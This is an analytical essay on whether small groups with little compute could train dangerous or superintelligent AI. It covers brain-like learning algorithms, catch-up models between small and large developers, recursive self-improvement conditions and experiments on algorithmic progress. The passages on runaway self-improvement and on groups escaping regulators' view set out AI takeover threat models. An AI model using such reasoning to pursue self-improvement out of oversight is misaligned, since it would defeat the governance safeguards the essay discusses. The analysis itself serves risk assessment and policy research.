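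| Brain at 10¹⁴, with the language-model ratio | 10³⁰ | 8 million years |

Training in a couple of weeks is therefore possible only if the true figure is at the very bottom of Carlsmith's range, or if training can save compute in ways the brain doesn't. Training in six months would be almost as worrying, though. The first three rows are all far below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the last two require more compute than any small group could get.

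Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for governance. Even if only a few regulated companies could afford the training, he expects the trained model to leak eventually, after which many people could run and adapt it. But that would be reuse of a large developer's model, which a regulator could have required the developer to guard.

Finding the algorithm would also take compute, which no estimate of the brain's compute includes. The brain's design evolved over hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of lifetimes. Researchers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, and they have brains to study, but they can't expect their first attempt to work. A thousand full-length training runs at 6 × 10²² FLOP each would use three times the compute used to train GPT-4. A small group could manage the search if most of the experiments can be much smaller than the final run, but groups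 with data centres would have the advantage if the algorithm's abilities appear only at full size.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky has gone further than Byrnes, saying that a superintelligence could probably run human-level AI on a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human engineers might eventually do it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim and thought the 286's 16 megabytes of memory were too little to hold the necessary knowledge. Yudkowsky has also argued that the brain leaves much room for improvement because its computation is, by his estimate, about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

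The writer Jacob Cannell disputed this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and a sequel. He argued that the thermodynamic limit is the wrong comparison, because an operation at that limit would be too slow and unreliable to use, each synapse handles more than one bit, and sending a signal along any known kind of wire also takes energy. He therefore thought the brain was already close to the best efficiency that physics allows. On this view, an AI could improve on the brain by using more hardware and power, but not by being a million times more efficient. Byrnes is not persuaded by arguments of this kind. He points out that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to move a signal, so its energy use is a poor guide to how much computing the brain needs.

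Byrnes seems right on that last point, which makes much of the dispute irrelevant to oversight. A gaming card draws about twenty times as much power as a brain but can still run from a wall socket. A small group is limited instead by how many operations and how much memory the algorithm needs.

Cannell's objection about memory therefore matters more here. He estimated that training human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly to provide enough memory to hold the system. These chips can do about a thousand operations in the time they take to fetch one byte from memory, whereas the brain's synapses both store and process information. At one byte per synapse, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s.

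Byrnes replied that the brain uses its synapses very inefficiently. He compared the cortex with language models and estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which a gaming graphics card could read through a hundred times a second. He lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell's criticism. In 2024 he conceded that he had overlooked people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes. He kept his main estimate, although 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

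Two H100s could hold it, so the correction raises the hardware needed from a gaming computer to a small server, which is no easier to find. Cannell's figure would make more difference, because 1,250 H100s would cost about $90,000 a day to rent and draw around 1.6 megawatts at the prices and power use given earlier. The company renting them out would have a chance to ask what they were for, though thousands of organisations could still afford to rent them for a few weeks.

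### Why nobody has found it, and what would come first

Economists and AI researchers can object to Byrnes that a method this valuable should attract so much effort that somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, and gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It may simply have been hard to solve, and the core of intelligence may be hard to discover too. His main answer is still that the brain shows there is something left to find.

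The same reply is also a reason to think an early discovery is less likely. Neuroscientists have been looking for decades, and one commenter saw no reason to expect success within five or ten years if language models stall. Another answered that trying is becoming much cheaper, and estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Many more groups will be able to try ideas at that scale, though the commenter did not think this alone justified more than about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

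Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, objected in more detail in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. Like Christiano, he expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, and he thinks it will first become useful on a very large cluster. He expects somebody with far more hardware to have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make progress even smoother.

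Greenblatt used AlphaZero as evidence against Byrnes. He estimated that taking a program like AlphaZero from a skilled human's level to well beyond the best human required 30 to 300 times more compute. If brain-like AI behaved the same way, a group that reached human level on ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 of them to make the same advance. That is still a modest cluster, but it would be easier for regulators to find than ten chips.

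Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, but argues that they will attract little notice because they will do nothing language models can't already do. He also argues that adding imitation would hinder a brain-like learner. Another commenter doubted Byrnes's argument because evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably contains several separate innovations. If there are twenty, finding a few might give a weak or expensive human-level AI, and the rest could take years. Someone else compared researchers to people copying a modern steam engine. The copy may not run until they add the last part, even though the original inventors built up to it through simpler engines that worked. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position, but those who develop a new method themselves would be more likely to have working versions throughout.

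Greenblatt put the chance at about 3% that a team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s would have a system go from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. He said he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. His estimate covers only part of Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years for this jump. A 3% chance of an event that could kill everyone is still too high for a regulator to ignore.

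Another objection is that small systems don't matter as long as large developers have much more capable ones to defend everyone else. Byrnes answers that an AI that could engineer a pandemic would be dangerous even if a more capable one existed elsewhere, because defence depends on institutions using the capabilities they have. Governments, for example, have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although they have plenty of power and intelligent people.

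### Whether progress takes many small steps

Byrnes's argument depends on a new method becoming efficient quickly. The history of language models seems to count against this, since researchers usually describe it as a long accumulation of improvements. Skarupke (2026) observes in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* that the code of a modern open model looks much like the 2017 Transformer, but that almost every detail has changed and the gains came from big and little improvements in a hundred directions. If a brain-like method had to go through the same process, it would probably start on large computers and take years to reach small ones.

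In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes replies that two estimates of this progress are misleading. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, have reduced training compute by less than a factor of ten since 2018, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year.

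Byrnes relies largely on a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without important innovations from those years. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining gain to the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with model size.

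Byrnes also divided up the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. As a rough guess, he attributed a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software that uses the chips better, and 8 to better training data. He says he didn't check these numbers carefully, and many other combinations would also multiply to 600.

Commenters disputed Byrnes's figures. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Hans Gundlach's team had not tested, and the team replied that their study deliberately stopped in mid-2023. The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of public models from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suspected that this was because Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books. Another commenter thought that experiments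 on small models could easily miss gains that appear in large ones. Within days, Byrnes had raised his estimate from between 3 and 5 to about 10, so the estimate is not reliable.

Even if Byrnes is right about learning algorithms, his estimate leaves out much of what made language models better. It excludes improvements in data, as well as the training by reward that taught the models to reason at length. He thinks a brain-like system wouldn't depend on human data and so wouldn't need the long work of improving that data, but this assumes that the new method has the properties he predicts. He doesn't consider the comparison with language models very strong evidence either way.

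### What the Riemann hypothesis now suggests

In 2025, Byrnes wasn't sure that companies would have proved the Riemann hypothesis even if they had spent billions of dollars on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians verified them with several proof-checkers the next day.

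The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Byrnes's argument in one way. The problem had gone unsolved for 167 years, and then the proof came with little warning. One week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to Yudkowsky (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A long record of failure is therefore poor evidence that a method for brain-like AI doesn't exist or is far off. Byrnes had also suggested that the solution to such a problem might look simple in hindsight. This one doesn't so far, since Claude's explanation of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, though Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow.

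The proof is stronger evidence against what Byrnes wrote about language models. He compared their role in finding a new kind of AI to that of Google or PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning, and thought existing human knowledge set a natural limit on what they could do. Alpöge chose the problem, brought two ideas together and steered Claude towards a promising approach. Claude then supplied long stretches of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered, which a search engine can't do, and no human had known the proof before.

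Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI. A new learning algorithm only partly meets that condition. Researchers can train a system and measure its performance, but a promising result on a toy problem may not carry over to full scale, and they have no equivalent of a proof-checker to find out whether it will. Byrnes's own test for human-level AI, building a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, is even less like a mathematics problem.

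### Who would find the method first

The recent mathematical results came mostly from large developers. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model, and that OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving an important open problem. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute the Riemann proof took. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Grey Enlightenment, acknowledges that Alpöge hasn't disclosed the amount, despite the firm conclusion in its title.

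There is some evidence that powerful AI will need little compute. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a 16-year-old used her own AI pipeline, run from a laptop, to solve some of the combinatorial conjectures resolved in November. Individuals with good ideas can evidently still contribute. But a pipeline run from a laptop may use models running in someone else's data centre, and these conjectures were much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis.

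Large developers would have a further advantage in searching for a compute-light method. If each experiment takes ten H100s and two weeks, a group with ten chips can try 26 ideas a year, while a developer with 10,000 chips can try 26,000. Large developers also have the best AI systems for proposing and programming the experiments, and would save a great deal of money if one succeeded.

More experiments don't guarantee that anyone tries the right idea. Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI will come from researchers who work with small models and publish what they find, often because they doubt that language models will get much further. Large developers could spend most of their effort improving what they already sell. Outsiders can also search with the help of open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. On balance, the events of 2026 make it more likely that a large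 developer's own systems will be first to find a way to build this kind of AI, but that still isn't a safe assumption.

Byrnes anticipated the suggestion that language models would discover the next kind of AI. He doubted it, and wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if they did, because his concern was the world after the discovery. But where the method is discovered matters a great deal for oversight. If it first appears inside a regulated company, officials could learn of it before outsiders do and require the company to keep it secret while people prepare.

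A compute threshold would not give officials that warning. A run of 6 × 10²² FLOP is less than 1% of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and 10,000 H100s could finish it in under five hours. A large developer might do many runs of that size for ordinary reasons. Officials would have to ask about results, for instance by requiring developers to report any method that reaches a known level of ability with far less compute. Chan and colleagues propose reports on research progress, which come closer to this than a FLOP count.

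Byrnes thinks a group far in the lead could deliberately slow things down by keeping its algorithm secret and using some of its lead to test its system carefully, but he expects a delay of months at most, not years. Leads in AI-assisted research may already be too small even for that. VentureBeat's list of November's results includes near-simultaneous proofs of a major result in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A learning algorithm is also easier to steal than a trained model, because an employee who understands it can leave with it in their head.

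## Formal models of small budgets: catching up and self-improvement

Even without Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm, a small group whose budget never grows can train a better model each year, because chips get cheaper and methods improve. The large developers benefit from the same improvements and also spend more every year, so it is less clear whether the group gets closer to them. The group's AI might also become good enough to improve itself on whatever hardware the group has. Researchers have built mathematical models of both catching up and self-improvement.

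### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as converting money into computing operations and those operations into performance. The first conversion depends on the price of chips and the second on the algorithm, and both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

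The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year. The same improvement causes both effects, so wider access doesn't necessarily reduce the leaders' advantage.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a capability that appears above a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the company reaches that level first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By then the company is far beyond it. They conclude from this order that overseeing large investors in compute helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

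That order follows from their assumptions that everyone has the same methods and enough data, and can use only the models they train themselves. The argument therefore applies to cheap replication, not to independent invention or the reuse of others' models. Pilz and colleagues discuss downloads and theft separately and, like Sastry and colleagues, make an exception for small specialised models in biology.

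The leaders also lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost no accuracy and everyone else can catch up.

### A worked example

Language models have something like a ceiling too. Their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls as training compute rises, but it never goes below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself:

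loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is effective compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses this formula with an α of 0.155 to compare a developer whose spending grows every year with one that always spends $1,000 on a training run. It calls the second developer's models "meek". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, extends the comparison to other measures of performance.

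Suppose both developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. Better chips and methods multiply everyone's effective compute by s each year, and the large developer also multiplies its spending by g. After t years, the difference between their losses is

gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [s^(−αt) − (s × g)^(−αt)]

Both terms in the brackets start at one and shrink towards zero. The large developer's term shrinks faster, so the gap first widens and then closes.

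For example, suppose α is 0.154 and s and g are both 4. The small developer's effective compute then grows fourfold a year and the large developer's grows sixteenfold. If both developers start with a loss of 1 above the floor, the gap between them peaks at 0.25 after 3.2 years, when the small developer's loss above the floor has fallen to 0.5 and the large developer's to 0.25. By then the large developer is spending 90 times as much as the small one.

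Loss is hard to interpret, so the table also shows the corresponding rate of success at tasks. The conversion follows Fogelson and colleagues in treating a task as a series of steps, each with a chance of error proportional to the loss above the floor. Both developers start with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour.

| Years | Ratio of spending | Gap in loss | Success at a one-hour task, small and large | Task length at 50% success, small and large |
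|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50%, 50% | 1 hour, 1 hour |
| 1 | 4 | 0.16 | 57%, 64% | 1.2 hours, 1.5 hours |
| 3.2 | 90 | 0.25 | 71%, 84% | 2 hours, 4 hours |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 79%, 92% | 3 hours, 8 hours |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 92%, 99% | 8 hours, 72 hours |

Spending can't grow like this for long. A developer that started at $1,000 would spend a billion dollars per run after ten years and a trillion after fifteen. But the gap in loss would also shrink if the large developer stopped increasing its spending, and Gundlach and colleagues find that a halt after five years makes little difference to the gap. The exponent matters more. Using the much smaller value from an earlier study of language models, they find that the gap takes about ten years to peak.

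### Bounded and unbounded measures

The last two columns of the table come from the same two models, but one shows the small developer catching up and the other shows it falling further behind. Fogelson and colleagues explain this by proving that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never lowers the score. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same maximum.

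On an unbounded measure, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof also requires the score to behave smoothly at large C. In the example, the large developer's compute has grown by a factor of 16^t and the small developer's by 4^t, so the logarithm of the first factor is always twice that of the second. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of log 2, so the gap would settle at a fixed size if the score grew exactly as fast as log log C. Very few measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

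These results also hold if compute grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth. But they describe the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap may widen for years before it closes.

Accuracy on a fixed set of tasks cannot exceed 100%, but the length of task that a model can complete half the time has no upper limit, because halving the chance of error at each step roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete. Similarly, a chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so further improvement hardly changes the win rate against people, but stronger programs still beat weaker ones.

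The two measures suggest opposite policies. A regulator who looks at accuracy would expect chip controls only to delay a rival, and would expect to need rules for a very large number of people. A regulator who looks at task length would expect the same controls to keep the rival behind, and would worry more about the power of the few leading developers. Fogelson and colleagues think each measure may be right for different capabilities, and that analysts have to decide which one reflects what people care about before saying whether a gap is closing.

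### Why a small gap can still matter

After ten years in the example, the two developers' models' success rates on one-hour tasks differ by seven percentage points, but the small developer's model fails about eight times as often. If an attack required twenty such tasks in a row, the large developer's model would complete it 82% of the time and the small developer's 19%. A small lead can also decide a contest, such as when one model looks for weaknesses in software that another is defending.

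Other dangers depend on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The large developers' lead is then irrelevant, as Byrnes argued about engineered pandemics. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a small developer that benefits from shared progress may eventually cross the threshold too, and in the example it does so whether the gap is closing or widening. Pilz and colleagues hope that large developers can use their lead for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design.

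If danger depends on a capability threshold, the useful measure is how much later the small developer crosses it than the large one. In the example, the small developer takes twice as long to reach any given capability, so it reaches in year six what the large developer reached in year three. Its delay therefore grows over time, even as its loss approaches the large developer's. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues take from past data, the small developer progresses 0.55 times as fast as the large one, instead of half as fast.

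In this example, limiting large training runs would remove the three years' warning without delaying the small developer. If a regulator stopped the large developer's spending from growing at the start, both developers would reach the dangerous capability in year six. If the large developer instead kept its new methods secret, and the small developer's efficiency therefore doubled each year rather than quadrupling, the large developer would still reach the capability in year three, but the small one would need until year twelve.

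The example takes shared progress as given. If large developers' experiments produce much of it, limiting their spending would slow the small developer too. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that frontier developers had become reluctant to publish their methods, which slowed their spread. A regulator who wants more time before cheap replication should therefore care at least as much about how methods spread as about the size of the largest run.

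Running a model that someone else has trained shortens the delay considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also model a user who does only this, on a fixed budget per token. They use the slowest of several estimates of how fast the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen, which is ninefold a year. Each tenfold fall in price lets this user run a model ten times larger, which took about a hundred times the compute to train. The gap therefore closes quickly, and it closes completely once the user can afford to run the largest model. This assumes that the developer makes the model available, which a regulator can influence.

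Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers have a clear lead a "governance window", because rules can then target a few organisations and those organisations can work out how to use powerful models safely. They doubt that limits on compute alone will keep capabilities from spreading afterwards. They are also unsure whether their results hold for models that learn from their own generated data or by trial and error, since these models are no longer learning to match a fixed body of human text. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from such training.

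### When AI research feeds on itself

All of this assumes that the small developer waits for other people's improvements, but it might not have to if its own AI could do the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a process would speed up without any more people or chips, which the paper calls a self-sustaining acceleration.

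Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In its basic form, the condition is

a + b × c > 1

The three elasticities are as follows:

- a is the response of research progress to the methods that researchers already have. Good methods can help them find more, but the easiest discoveries come first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below one.
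- b is the response of research progress to the capability of the AI systems that help with it.
- c is the response of AI capability to better methods, with training compute held constant.

Better methods thus affect research directly, through a, and by making AI more capable, through b and c together. For growth to speed up, the sum of these two effects has to exceed one, because the growth rate is new progress divided by existing efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore has to raise new progress by more than 1%. If it raises new progress by less than 1%, the growth rate falls and the process fades.

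To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. For self-improvement to sustain itself, doubling efficiency must at least double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

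The actual figure seems to be lower. Studies in early 2025 found no clear productivity benefit from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, and at that rate doubling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, but 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising. The 15% requirement is also uncertain. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that figure is used and the rest is unchanged, the requirement falls to about 7%, which 9% would meet.

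Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly open result by separating two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, and it has to do more work per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

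Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed one for an explosion to occur. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed one in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency is the lower one in 80% of the simulations.

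He suggests that governments wanting to prevent runaway progress focus on efficiency, because in his model lowering its return by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate. Slowing efficiency gains would also hold back small groups, since these gains make models cheaper to copy and run. But efficiency gains are harder to observe than a data centre, and many of them save ordinary users money.

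### The experimental-compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether this compute limits progress. If it does, extra AI researchers add little.

The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below one, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion would then require the direct effect, a in the condition above, to exceed one by itself. In that case, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill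 and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If only the amount of compute matters, the estimate is 2.58, which means that researchers could easily substitute for compute.

However, the companies' models were also growing, so the cost of an experiment close to the size of the newest model rose faster than the cost of researchers. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate falls to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

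The data are too weak to decide between these results. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what they used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. The first estimate is also insecure, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

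Progress could still be fast despite a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which the elasticity is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would still fit a year of progress into about twelve days.

### What changes when compute is small and fixed

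The condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include the size of the project, so in principle a group with eight chips could meet it as well as a developer with 10,000, though the smaller group would progress much more slowly. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the growth rate depends on research effort raised to a power of at most one, and this power is lower when parallel researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

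Suppose the large developer's methods double in efficiency every four months, and the small group has 1/1,250 of its compute and labour. If no work is duplicated, so that progress is proportional to these inputs, the small group's first doubling would take over 400 years. If progress instead scales with the square root of the inputs, it would take about twelve years. Any acceleration would start from this much slower pace. Shared progress in the earlier example doubles efficiency every six months, so a group using ordinary methods would gain far more by copying other people's improvements than by making its own.

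A small group isn't necessarily short of experiments, though. That depends on how much research compute it has relative to the size of the model it wants to build. In a year, ten thousand H100s can do about twelve training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and eight H100s can do about a hundred runs of 10²¹ FLOP. If a dangerous system needs only 10²¹ FLOP, the small group can test plenty of ideas at full size. If it needs 10²⁵, the group can't complete even one run and has to hope that results from small models carry over to large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies whether such results carry over as a central disagreement about software explosions in general.

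Cunningham and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. A small group could afford such an agent, but the agent would probably soon stop finding improvements.

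Many improvements may also depend on having a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available compute sets a limit on capability that better methods cannot raise. One of Tadepalli's four sources on efficiency counts only the gains in training that don't depend on scale. With that source alone, his efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, and a small group would have no prospect of sustained acceleration.

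But researchers may have found methods that work best on large computers because they had large computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people or AI systems restricted to a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. The estimates above can't rule this out, because they all come from an industry whose compute was growing rapidly. Experiments that train small models with old and new methods can at least show how much past progress was available to someone without a data centre.

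## Experiments on who gains from better methods

A better training method helps a small group only if it works with little compute. Researchers test this by training models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The ratio is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one takes 10²⁰, the gain is threefold.

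The gain from a better method can depend on how much compute the developer has. A method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of three at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 30 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a scale-dependent improvement benefits the large developer ten times as much as the small one. Most estimates of algorithmic progress use a single number for all developers, so they can't show this difference.

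### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares published estimates of how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls. The best-known estimate, from 2024, is about threefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. It covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

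Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests, and assumed that capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a family share a training recipe, and they average 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Among the models with the best methods for their time, it fell by a factor of about nine each year.

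The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, because a lower k attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 models differ, and give an overall range of 1 to 50. They also assumed that k stays the same over time, which rules out scale-dependent improvements, and they say they had too little data to test for them.

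The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each level on an index of ten tests, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median fall in the compute needed to reach a level was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

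A commenter suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method exaggerates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, though their own forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

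Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI comparison, gives tenfold a year as a personal best guess, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The data are poor because developers rarely publish their training compute and tests soon become too easy to be useful. Several estimates also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any one time. If that assumption is wrong, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

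Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Scher measured how little compute a follower needs to match an existing model, which is the right measure if the concern is replication. But followers often use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its larger teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute. A group that catches up this way relies partly on someone having already trained the larger model, and would progress more slowly without access to it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out, which is one reason to prefer their lower figure for a group working alone.

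### Taking the improvements out one at a time

None of these estimates shows which improvements produced the savings. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that Byrnes relied on. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

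Most components made little difference. For example, different schedules for slowing learning towards the end of training changed the result by less than 5%. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 44%, and a newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 67%. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps signals inside the network at a steady size.

The gains also don't simply multiply. Multiplying the gains from four changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't suit one another, so measuring progress this way would overstate the contribution of better engines.

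They also compared the modern Transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network. Multiplying the separate improvements predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They then included other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of two for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, three for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured gain gives about 76. The published estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000, so small models could account for less than 1% of it.

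The rest seems to come mostly from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. In the formula for loss used earlier to compare large and small budgets, the exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

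where C is the compute used to train the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A Transformer with its later refinements removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those refinements help large and small developers about equally.

A second scale-dependent change concerned how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Advice published in 2020 was to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Research on a model called Chinchilla showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. Following the 2020 advice wastes little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

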